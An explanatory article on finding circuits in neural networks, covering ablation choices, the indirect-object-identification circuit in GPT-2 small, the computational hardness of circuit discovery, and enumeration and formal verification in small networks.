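# Sampling and permutation methods for finding which components of a neural network produce a behaviour

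## What is a circuit, and how is one candidate tested?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internals of a trained neural network to try to work out how it computes its outputs. Researchers typically start with one narrow behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, and look for the small part of the network that produces it, which they call a circuit. Testing one proposed circuit takes little compute, but every extra component doubles the number of possible circuits, so nobody can test them all. Researchers instead draw candidates at random, shuffle the order in which they remove components, or estimate the result of a test without running it. All of these methods depend on the test of a single candidate.

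### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Two kinds of component read from this stream and add their output to it. Attention heads move information between token positions, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token.

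A computational graph represents each component of a network as a node, and each route by which one component's output enters another as an edge. A circuit is a subset of the graph's nodes or edges proposed as the source of a behaviour. Edges can skip layers. A head in layer 2 writes into the same residual stream that a head in layer 9 reads, so the graph joins them directly. These layer-skipping edges are the main reason the graphs are so dense. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes including them as the convention of many earlier works.

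GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 heads, arranged in 12 layers of 12, and 12 MLP layers. Each head has three inputs: a query and a key, which together determine the positions it reads from, and a value, which determines what it copies. Every earlier component has a separate edge to each of the three. There are 66 ways to pair an earlier layer with a later one, and each pair of layers contains 144 pairs of heads. With three edges per pair of heads, that makes 28,512 edges between heads, the same figure as in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026). Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count 32,491 edges in all. The other 3,979 involve the MLP layers, the initial token embedding or the output.

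The researcher chooses how detailed the graph is. If every component has a separate copy at every token position, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on the task described below and Llama-3-8B has more than 25 million, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). The researcher can also use individual neurons as nodes, or ignore edges and study only GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads.

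### Indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time across 100,000 sentences.

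Their circuit consists of 26 attention heads, which they found by tracing influence backwards from the output. It finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Duplicate token heads do this directly, while previous token heads and induction heads do it together by recognising a repeated pattern. Four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) use this signal to turn the attention of three name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers reduce the model's preference for "Mary", perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers are mostly inactive, but take over the copying if the regular name movers are missing.

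The figure of 26 counts only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running, and when they removed all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. "26 out of 144 heads" is therefore a fair description of the circuit, but calling it "the part of GPT-2 that does IOI" slightly overstates what it includes. Later papers have also redrawn the circuit to suit their own graphs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as a reference and represents it as 963 edges.

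### One test, step by step

A test needs a set of prompts and a score. For IOI the usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averaged over the prompts. A logit is the raw number the model assigns to a possible next token before it converts these numbers into probabilities. GPT-2 small scores 3.56. A gap of that size on a single prompt would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) points out that taking the difference cancels out the effect of components that raise both logits equally.

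The main alternative is to compare the circuit's next-token probabilities with those of the intact network, using a standard measure of difference called KL divergence. Li and Janson prefer this because it measures how closely the circuit imitates the network rather than how well it does the task. Some components may make the network slightly worse at IOI but better at other tasks, and a circuit chosen purely for its IOI score would leave them out.

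Next, the researcher replaces the output of each component outside the candidate with another value, a step called ablation. To get these values, Wang and colleagues wrote a second set of sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They ran the network on these sentences and recorded each head's average output at each position, separately for each template.

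The network then runs on the original IOI prompt, with the stored value replacing the output of each component outside the candidate. Components inside the candidate compute normally, though their inputs now include the stored values. If the candidate is a set of edges, a head may pass its real output to one later head and a stored value to another. A test on whole nodes is easier to pass than one on edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that testing whole nodes can inflate a circuit's apparent quality, because components can use connections that the search never identified.

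Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with everything else ablated, reproduces the full network's behaviour. The 26 heads have an average logit difference of about 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full network, or 87%. This percentage depends on the order of the calculation. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) divided prompt by prompt and then averaged, and got substantially higher percentages.

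An evaluation is one such measurement, with one chosen set of components ablated. It takes one forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) per prompt. Geng and colleagues, for example, score each candidate on 100 prompts with three different sources of replacement values, which takes 300 passes. The stored values only need to be computed once, since every later evaluation can reuse them. *MechRL* (2026), a recent method for automated search, also reports the computation needed to find a circuit as a number of passes. This measure allows a fair comparison between methods that otherwise have little in common.

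### What to put in place of a removed component

Three replacement values are common. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Activation patching, also called resample ablation, sets it to its value on another prompt, usually a corrupted version of the original, such as the same sentence with different names.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a component's output. Later components may rely on a head's typical output as a constant background, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. Using the mean instead keeps that background. It removes what varies between prompts (which name a head outputs) and preserves what stays the same (that it outputs a name at all). But the mean can be a value the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of outputs that lie on a circle, whose mean is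 the centre, where no output falls. A patched value is one the network does produce, although it may conflict with the rest of the sentence.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's value. Replacement deletes the information the component carried, and the test should measure the effect of that loss. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a network uses a single component to distinguish two inputs. Deleting that component's information should leave the network with a 50% probability on each answer, but patching in the component's value from the other input makes it assign 100% to the wrong one.

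To see how much spoofing matters, they fitted for each component of GPT-2 small the constant that does the least damage to performance on IOI. For the median component, this damage was 11% of that from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation, 18% of that from patching with a random IOI sentence, and 89% of that from patching with a matched sentence in which only the names differed. The fitted constant does the least damage of any constant by definition, but the sizes of the differences are striking. They suggest that most of the damage measured with the cruder methods comes from the replacement itself, and that a well-matched corrupted prompt avoids much of it. The fitted constants depend on the circuit under test, so refitting them for every candidate would take too much computation in a search over thousands.

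The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings are known. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries token positions and nothing else that the model uses. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching that edge changes nothing and the edge looks irrelevant. Setting it to zero removes the position information, which makes the edge look essential. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, but their patching-based searches failed to find it. When Miller and colleagues scored the same type of search against the edges that matter under patching, it recovered them perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits an IOI circuit that includes the machinery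 for deciding to output a name, while mean ablation suits one that only picks the right name.

The published 87% score for the real IOI circuit holds for one combination of replacement value, nodes or edges, and token positions. Other reasonable combinations gave scores above 100% (the circuit favours "Mary" by more than the full network does) or below 0% (it favours "John").

Newer evidence suggests that the choice of ablation method affects how circuits rank as well as their scores. Geng and colleagues made small and large swaps in published circuits to produce rivals of equal size, then checked how often the rival that agreed less with the intact network's answers on fresh prompts got the higher faithfulness score. For IOI this happened in 6.1% of pairs under patching, 24.7% under mean ablation and 19.5% under zero ablation. They also used patching to measure agreement, which biases the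 comparison in its favour. That bias doesn't explain the results for a second task, comparing years, where the worse circuit scored higher in 6.2% of pairs under mean ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. A faithfulness score is therefore close to meaningless unless its ablation method is reported. *CircuitKIT*, a software library by Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), addresses this problem by reporting several checks instead of a single number.

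### Three components, eight subsets

Suppose a network has three components, A, B and C. Each is either kept or ablated, which gives eight possible subsets of kept components. The behaviour occurs (score 1) if C is kept together with A or B. Otherwise the score is 0.

| Components kept | Score | Minimal circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| A | 0 | no |
| B | 0 | no |
| C | 0 | no |
| A, B | 0 | no |
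| A, C | 1 | yes |
| B, C | 1 | yes |
| A, B, C | 1 | no |

A minimal circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains no smaller circuit that also does. Here there are two, {A, C} and {B, C}. The full set also reproduces the behaviour, but it isn't minimal because either A or B can be removed. A behaviour may therefore have more than one minimal circuit, and a researcher who stops after finding {A, C} has a perfectly faithful circuit that omits B, which the network also uses.

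This also happens in real networks. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They used a similar either-or example to argue that an explanation should include both routes, and they sampled subsets of their own circuit to look for missing parts. Their definition of "minimal" is therefore looser than the one above. It requires only that each component matter once some others are removed, so {A, B, C} qualifies, because A matters when B is absent.

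### What a researcher can draw at random

Sampling can mean three things in this field, two of which are sampling subsets and sampling orderings. To sample a subset, we flip a coin for each component, keep those that come up heads, and run one evaluation on the result. To sample an ordering, we shuffle the list of components, start with all of them ablated, and restore them one at a time. In an example with three components, restoring them in the order A, C, B gives scores of 0, 0, 1, 1, where the first score is for the fully ablated network. The score rises by 1 when C is restored. This is C's marginal contribution, the change in score when one component joins a given set of others. In the order C, A, B, the score rises when A is restored instead, so A gets the credit.

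The third possibility is to sample prompts while holding the components fixed. The toy network has no prompts, but an IOI score is an average over a sample of sentences, so it has sampling uncertainty. More of one kind of sampling doesn't make up for too little of another. We can learn a lot about the components by scoring ten thousand random subsets on the same twenty sentences, but we would still know very little about whether the result holds for other sentences.

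The word "permutation" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a random ordering of components, as above, but a permutation test is an unrelated statistical tool that shuffles the pairing of two sets of measurements to see what chance alone would give. Suppose a researcher has the logit difference of both the full network and the circuit on each of 100 prompts, and wants to know whether the two rise and fall together. She computes their correlation, then shuffles the circuit's values across prompts and recomputes it, repeating this a thousand times. If hardly any of the shuffled correlations are as high as the original, chance is a poor explanation for it. The test uses only measurements she already has, whereas a random ordering requires a new evaluation of the network for every component restored.

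## Why can't every candidate be tested?

### Counting the candidates

A network with n components has 2ⁿ candidate circuits. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2.2 × 10⁴³.

Suppose a computer could run a million evaluations per second. This is a generous assumption, because if each evaluation uses 100 prompts, the computer has to run GPT-2 small 100 million times per second. Testing every subset of heads would still take about 7 × 10²⁹ years, far longer than the universe's age of about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years.

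Faster hardware helps little. If a computer can test every subset of 36 components in one day, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only 46 components in the same time, because ten extra components multiply the number of subsets by about a thousand. A complete search is therefore practical only in very small networks.

Knowing the circuit's size in advance helps, but not enough. If the researcher knew that the circuit had exactly 26 heads, like Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit, about 3 × 10²⁸ candidates would remain. The same computer would need more than 900 trillion years to test them.

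Defining circuits as sets of edges gives far more candidates. Li and Janson's count of 32,491 edges gives about 10⁹⁷⁸¹ subsets. About 10¹⁸⁸² of those subsets have exactly 963 edges, the size of Geng and colleagues' version of the IOI circuit.

### The odds of a lucky draw

Random sampling would avoid the need to test every candidate if good circuits turned up often enough. Suppose that the published 26 heads are the only right answer for IOI, and that a researcher samples subsets by tossing a coin for each of the 144 heads. The chance that a subset includes all 26 is 2⁻²⁶, or about 1 in 67 million.

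The imaginary computer could make 67 million draws in about a minute, but at ten evaluations per second they would take 78 days. A subset that contains all 26 heads also contains, on average, 59 of the other 118, so the researcher would have cut the network from 144 heads to about 85 without learning which 26 of them mattered. The chance that the coin tosses pick exactly those 26 heads is 1 in 2¹⁴⁴.

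The coin doesn't have to be fair, but changing its bias swaps one problem for another:

| Chance of keeping each head | Chance that all 26 survive | Average number of other heads kept |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 21 |
| 50% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 59 |
| 90% | 6% | 106 |
| 99% | 77% | 117 |

A random subset is likely to succeed only if the researcher keeps nearly every head, and then the researcher learns very little from the success. Drawing exactly 26 heads each time is no better, because the average draw includes fewer than five of the circuit's heads. A search can improve on blind sampling by using partial scores to decide what to try next.

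These odds hold only if exactly one set of heads reproduces the behaviour. If many subsets did, random draws would find one sooner. Failed draws can't rule this out. After a million failures in a row, a researcher could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in a million subsets work, but that could still be as many as about 7 × 10³⁷ of the 2¹⁴⁴ subsets.

### Is there a shortcut?

A problem can have a huge number of candidates and still be easy to solve. Suppose we want to connect 144 towns by road as cheaply as possible, and could build a road between any two of them. There are about 3 × 10³⁰⁶ ways to connect them all without a loop, far more than there are subsets of GPT-2 small's heads. Yet a laptop can find the cheapest way almost instantly, by repeatedly adding the cheapest remaining road that doesn't complete a loop.

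This is the minimum spanning tree problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) use it in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* to warn against inferring a problem's difficulty from the size of its search space. They prove that most versions of circuit discovery have no similar shortcut, assuming some standard conjectures in computer science.

Their proofs concern multi-layer perceptrons, which are feedforward networks without attention heads. They define a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are deleted, which amounts to zero ablation. The basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit within a given size limit, if one exists, for a given network and a single input.

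Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains the problems for which a proposed solution is fast to check, even if it is slow to find. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem despite decades of trying, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP.

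Finding a sufficient circuit of limited size for one input is NP-complete. It is in NP because checking a proposed circuit takes one run of the circuit and one of the full network. To show that it is NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues start from the NP-hard problem of finding k people in a crowd who all know one another, and build a network in which finding a small circuit would solve that problem.

The network has an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of people who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron is active only if the circuit includes the neurons for both people. The output neuron is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are active, because a group of k people contains that many pairs.

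When k = 3, the output needs three active pair neurons. These pairs involve at least four people unless they come from three people who all know one another. The network therefore has a sufficient circuit of eight neurons (three people, three pairs, the input and the output) exactly when the crowd contains such a trio. The same reasoning works for any k. A fast method for finding small circuits would also find groups of k people who all know one another, and so could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly.

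### Why small circuits and shallow networks don't help

The network in this proof has only four layers, one input neuron and one output neuron, and all its working connections have a weight of 1. Circuits can therefore be hard to find even in a shallow network.

We might also hope that small circuits can be found quickly, even in a large network. Trying every set of 10 neurons takes about 2.6 × 10²³ evaluations in a network of 1,000 neurons, and about a thousand times as many in a network of 2,000. If the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, a faster algorithm exists. Its running time may still grow enormously with the circuit's size, but doubling the size of the network multiplies that time by a factor that doesn't depend on the circuit's size.

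Adolfi and colleagues show that circuit discovery is fixed-parameter intractable, meaning that it has no such algorithm (again assuming a standard conjecture), even if the circuit's size and the network's depth, weights and numbers of inputs and outputs all stay small. The problem becomes tractable if the network's total number of neurons stays small, or if its depth and width both do, but the algorithm used to prove this tries every subset.

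Finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output on a given input is also NP-complete, and so is finding a small set that, when patched with values from another input, produces that input's output. Changing the replacement value therefore doesn't remove the difficulty. But finding neurons that are active for one set of inputs and inactive for another is easy, because the researcher can check each neuron separately. Circuits are harder to find because the effect of one component depends on which others are present.

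This also makes it hard to check for backups. Proving that a behaviour survives the loss of any few components may require testing a vast number of combinations, but a researcher can test every combination from a short list. For example, Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 13 name mover, negative name mover and backup name mover heads in total, so 8,192 evaluations would cover every combination of losses among them.

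### One input or every input

A circuit that matches the network on one input may fail on the next. If the researcher wants a match on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit becomes hard, because a network with n binary inputs has 2ⁿ possible inputs. The problem is then to decide whether there is a circuit whose output agrees with the network's on every input. Problems of this form make up a class called Σ₂ ("sigma two"), which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a circuit of limited size that works for every input is Σ₂-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class.

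A researcher can translate the one-input problem into a question about whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Engineers have spent decades building programs to answer such questions, and these programs often work well even though the questions are hard in theory. The every-input problem has no efficient translation of this kind.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set can fail elsewhere. The theorem can't show how often that happens, but Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide some evidence from small image classifiers. They found circuits with an ordinary search that tested faithfulness on sample images. They then checked each circuit on every slight alteration of those images, using verification software that can prove a property holds throughout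 a continuous range of inputs. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits stayed faithful throughout.

Using the verifier at every step of the search produced circuits that all passed and were only slightly larger. But the search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a third of a second for the ordinary method. The networks were also small, and the verifier covered only slight changes to known images, which are far fewer than all possible inputs.

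### Counting and approximating

Random sampling works well when good circuits are common, so it would be useful to know how many there are. Counting solutions is generally harder than finding one, and counting problems have their own complexity class, #P ("sharp P"). Adolfi and colleagues show that counting sufficient circuits within a size limit is #P-complete when the circuits must work for one input and #P-hard when they must work for every input. The same holds for counting minimal circuits. In general, then, a researcher can't quickly calculate the probability of drawing a good circuit before sampling.

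Settling for a nearly minimal circuit doesn't always make the search fast. Adolfi and colleagues rule out a fast algorithm that always finds a sufficient circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. They also rule out a scheme that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum size, taking longer for smaller percentages. The second result doesn't exclude a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

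They also consider algorithms that sometimes fail. One kind is always fast and gives the right answer with high probability, another is always right and usually fast, and a third is always fast but wrong on a small number of networks. They conclude that none of these can solve the hard versions of circuit discovery. This is the most important result for sampling methods because it means that random draws can't provide a general way around the difficulty. It is also less secure than the others, since the appendix gives only a short proof sketch that relies on an argument from earlier work and on several conjectures.

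### A goal that takes eight evaluations

Adolfi and colleagues also propose a less demanding target, the quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a component whose removal makes the circuit fail. Its other components may be useless, whereas every component of a minimal circuit is a breaking point.

Such a circuit is easy to find by removing the components one at a time, in any order, until none are left. The full network passes the faithfulness test by definition, and we assume that the empty one fails, so at some step the removal of a component must turn a pass into a fail. That component is a breaking point, and the set just before its removal is a quasi-minimal circuit. This holds however the components interact.

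We can find the crossing by binary search instead of testing every step. With 144 heads, we start by testing the network with the first 72 removed. If it passes, there must be a crossing between 72 and 144 removals, and if it fails, there must be one between 0 and 72. Either way, the remaining interval starts with a pass and ends with a fail, so we can test its midpoint and halve it again. For n components, this takes at most log₂(n) evaluations, rounded up, which is 8 for 144 heads and 15 for 32,491 edges.

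The algorithm in the paper's appendix works the same way. It labels the full network "YES" and the empty one "NO", tests the halfway point, and stops when a YES and a NO are adjacent. After a failed test, it is supposed to return to the YES at the start of "the original sequence". This must mean the start of the current interval, because otherwise the interval wouldn't always halve. The appendix gives the complexity as roughly n log n rather than log n, apparently because it includes the work within each evaluation. Hadad and colleagues restate it as log n evaluations.

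The appendix assumes that the empty network fails. This isn't always true, because a network with everything ablated still produces an output, which could happen to be the right one. Checking this takes one extra evaluation. A researcher using a graded score, such as the logit difference, also has to choose a threshold for passing.

The three-component network from earlier, where the behaviour needs C together with A or B, shows how much depends on the order:

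| Order of removal | Tests passed before the first fail | Quasi-minimal circuit | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | {A, B, C}, {B, C} | {B, C} | B |
| B, C, A | {A, B, C}, {A, C} | {A, C} | C |
| C, A, B | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} | C |

The first two orders lead to minimal circuits. In the third, the first removal breaks the behaviour, so the "circuit" is the entire network.

In a larger network, a random order usually gives a result close to this. Suppose that 26 of 144 heads are indispensable and the other 118 do nothing. The behaviour breaks when the first indispensable head is removed, which in a random order happens, on average, between the fifth and sixth removals. The quasi-minimal circuit would then contain about 140 heads. An ideal order, with all the useless heads first, would leave exactly 26. The method needs only eight evaluations because it doesn't include the hard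 part, choosing a good order, for which Adolfi and colleagues suggest using gradients or another heuristic.

They also think quasi-minimality explains the mixed record of existing search methods. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal has little effect. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look like minimal ones but contain many unnecessary parts.

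### What more evaluations buy

Hadad and colleagues rank quasi-minimality lowest of four grades. Their example is a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. It combines the components' outputs with XOR, under which two identical signals cancel out. Component 1 outputs x₂, components 2 and 3 both output x₁, components 4 and 5 both output x₁ XOR x₂, and component 6 always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

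| Grade | Requirement, besides faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the circuit | {1, 6} |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | {1, 2, 3} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists inside it | {2, 4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere | {1} |

The set {1, 2, 3} shows why it isn't enough to test components one at a time. Removing only 2 or only 3 leaves an x₁ that nothing cancels, so each looks essential, but removing both does no harm. "Minimal circuit", as defined earlier, corresponds to the subset-minimal grade.

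A search can reach local minimality by going through the components repeatedly, removing any that the circuit stays faithful without, until a full pass removes nothing. For 144 heads, this takes at most 10,440 evaluations. A single pass of 144 evaluations gives a subset-minimal circuit, but only if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network violates this condition because adding component 2 to the faithful circuit {1} makes it unfaithful.

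### Are trained networks easier?

All these hardness results describe the worst case. They show that no fast algorithm works for every network as networks grow, but not that any particular network is difficult. Adolfi and colleagues designed the network in their proof to encode a hard puzzle, and training may never produce anything like it. Their theorems also treat individual neurons as the components, so they are relevant to the MLP layers inside transformers but don't directly cover a search over 144 attention heads.

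Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easier to find. Redundancy could help, because a search is more likely to find a circuit if many circuits produce the same behaviour, but the researcher would then have several competing explanations and no obvious way to choose between them. They add that the evidence so far "speaks against" trained networks being easy, citing experiments in which search methods found unfaithful or unnecessarily large circuits, or gave very different results between tasks.

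That evidence is fairly weak, because a better method might succeed on a network where another did poorly. The result on algorithms that err on a small number of networks is a stronger argument. If the proof sketch is right, there are too many hard cases to dismiss as exceptions. But trained networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks, and they could still be among the easy ones.

Hadad and colleagues, however, found a way to show that a circuit is as small as possible without testing every alternative. It uses blocking sets, which are groups of components that break the behaviour when removed together from the full network. If the faithfulness test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set. The size of the smallest collection that includes a member of every known blocking set is therefore a lower limit on the size of any faithful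 circuit.

In the three-component network, the smallest blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}. Any circuit must contain C and at least one of A and B, so {A, C}, with two components, is as small as a circuit can be. Finding the smallest set that contains a component from every blocking set is itself an NP-complete problem, though existing solvers often handle it well.

Hadad and colleagues searched small image classifiers for blocking sets of up to three components, which gave a lower limit on circuit size. They compared this limit with the circuits found by removing components one at a time in a single pass. Some of those circuits were exactly as small as the limit allowed, so in these cases the simple search had found a smallest possible circuit, even though the problem is intractable in general.

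GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 497,784 sets of up to three, so the same check would take about half a million evaluations. The lower limit also depends on monotonicity, meaning that adding a head to a passing circuit never makes it fail. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the logit difference, so adding one to a circuit that barely passes could make it fail, and the lower limit would no longer be reliable.

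## What does a complete search find in very small networks?

When a network has only a few components, a researcher can test every subset. The six-component XOR network that Hadad and colleagues use as an example has 64 subsets, few enough to check by hand. Sixteen of them output x₂ on every input, as the full network does. Five of those sixteen are minimal circuits: {1}, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. {1}, {2, 4} and {3, 5} have no components in common.

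Hadad and colleagues built this network to illustrate a point, so it could be unusual. But complete searches of small trained networks have also found many alternative circuits.

### Counting circuits in trained networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained very small multi-layer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. They then listed the possible circuits and looked for those that made no errors. A Boolean function of two variables has only four inputs, so a researcher can test a circuit on all of them.

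They asked whether circuits are identifiable. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. By analogy, a circuit is identifiable if only one explanation passes the field's usual tests. In these networks many explanations passed, because several different circuits reproduced the same function without error.

A circuit also needs an interpretation, which here means identifying the logic gate each neuron implements. Méloux and colleagues found that one circuit could have several interpretations. For example, a neuron that is active on every input except (0, 0) is an OR gate if "active" means true, but a NOR gate if "active" means false. They also worked in reverse, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for a part of the network that responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms fitted the same network,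 and a single algorithm could fit several parts of it.

The number of valid explanations grew substantially with network size, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes in its review of this work. In a larger network that classifies images of digits, Méloux and colleagues searched only the last part, with layer sizes 3, 3, 3 and 1, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

That part has 21 connections, so it has about 2.1 million subsets. If each valid circuit is a different subset, a random draw would find one about once in 650 tries. This is far more likely than the 1 in 2¹⁴⁴ chance of drawing a single correct set of GPT-2 small's heads, but the circuit found would be one of thousands of valid ones.

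The digit classifier supports their argument that the problem also occurs in larger networks. Each of the 3,209 circuits becomes a valid circuit for the whole classifier if we keep all the earlier layers, so the whole classifier has at least 3,209 valid circuits, and searching the earlier layers could only add more. This argument holds for valid circuits, but a valid circuit needn't be minimal. Some of the 3,209 could be others with harmless extra connections, just as the XOR network has sixteen faithful circuits but only five minimal ones.

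### Choosing between tied circuits

*Which Circuit Is It?*, a series of forum posts from 2026, repeats this kind of search and tries to break the ties. It uses networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of two to four neurons, trained on logic gates such as XOR and AND. A network with three neurons in each hidden layer and one output has 18 connections, and so 262,144 subsets of connections.

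For XOR, several sets of neurons gave the right answer on all four inputs, and many of these sets weren't contained in one another. Each set could also be wired in several ways. Choosing the fewest connections didn't narrow these to one circuit, because some circuits with different wiring tied for the fewest. Adding noise to the inputs, or using inputs far outside the normal range, such as 10 in place of 1, didn't do so either, because two sets of neurons, numbered 34 and 44, still performed about equally well.

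How the network was trained also affected the comparison. When the training inputs included some noise, the leading circuits behaved much like the full network even on unfamiliar inputs. Without the noise, they diverged widely on inputs other than the four standard ones, and their ranking depended on the test, since one circuit was more robust to noise and another generalised better.

The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, compares the candidates by changing the values of individual neurons. If a neuron belongs to the circuit, changing it should affect the circuit's output and the full network's output in the same way. Circuit 34 did slightly better than circuit 44 on this test. Most circuits passed when the changes were extreme, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at extreme values, so extreme changes didn't help to separate the candidates. Changing neurons outside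 the circuit should make no difference. Small changes to these neurons had very little effect, but extreme changes affected the full network enough that every candidate failed.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post, treats the whole circuit as one unit and applies four patching tests:

| Test | Input | Values replaced | Result expected of a good circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | corrupted | the circuit's, with originals | behaviour returns |
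| Necessity | original | the circuit's, with corrupted ones | behaviour disappears |
| Completeness | corrupted | everything else's, with originals | behaviour stays absent |
| Independence | original | everything else's, with corrupted ones | behaviour remains |

Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity. Only circuit 34 scored highest on completeness and independence, the two tests that replace values outside the circuit. Independence is essentially the usual faithfulness test with activation patching, so a circuit that works well in isolation can still do worse when the rest of the network sends it misleading values.

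The four tests identified one set of neurons but couldn't distinguish between the ways of wiring it, which all scored the same. These scores come from one tiny network and four inputs. They show that wirings can remain tied after a long series of tests, but not how often this happens.

### Proof over a continuous range of inputs

Enumeration can cover every circuit, but only on inputs that the researcher can list. Formal verification covers infinitely many inputs, but for one circuit at a time. Hadad and colleagues use it to provide two kinds of guarantee. The first concerns the input:

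‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of a sample image

Here f_G(z) is the full network's output on image z, and f_C(z) is the output when everything outside the circuit is fixed at a chosen value, which was zero in the experiments. The guarantee is that the two outputs differ by at most the tolerance δ for any change to the image within the limit ε. It doesn't cover other replacement values.

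The other guarantee keeps the sample image fixed and varies the replacement values. The circuit must stay within the tolerance for every combination of values that the components outside it could take on any image in a given region. This partly answers the complaint that a faithfulness score depends on an arbitrary choice of ablation, although the researcher still has to choose the region.

To check the input guarantee, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same image. They then use the verification program α,β-CROWN to determine whether any image in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. For the ablation guarantee, the circuit and the full network receive separate images, and the replacement values come from the full network.

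This kind of verifier calculates limits on the output across the whole region instead of testing images one at a time. If the largest possible difference is within the tolerance, the guarantee holds everywhere in the region. The calculated limits can be wider than the true ones, so the verifier may fail to certify a faithful circuit. A search that relies on it could then keep unnecessary components.

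Hadad and colleagues ran this on small vision networks of the kind used in verification competitions. The components were neurons in a network for handwritten digits, and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in networks for everyday photos, traffic signs and runway images. When they searched with ordinary zero or mean ablation, between 33% and 63% of the circuits they found met the ablation guarantee, depending on the dataset and method. All the circuits from the certified search met it, and they were about the same size as the others. On the digits, they were slightly smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 19 or 20.

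The certified search was again slow, averaging between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited on state-of-the-art models. For now, certified search can give very reliable answers about small networks, but it can't replace sampling in large ones.

Certification can also strengthen the guarantee of minimality by making the faithfulness test monotonic, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Without this property, a single pass of removals may not give a minimal circuit. If the verifier has certified a circuit against every possible replacement value for the missing components, restoring one of them can't break the circuit, because its real value is among those already covered.

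This argument holds only if the verifier checks both guarantees together and the region for replacement values includes the region for inputs. Every mixture of activations from two images in the region must also be one that some image in the region could produce. This last condition is demanding because half the activations from one traffic sign combined with half from another may not match any real image.

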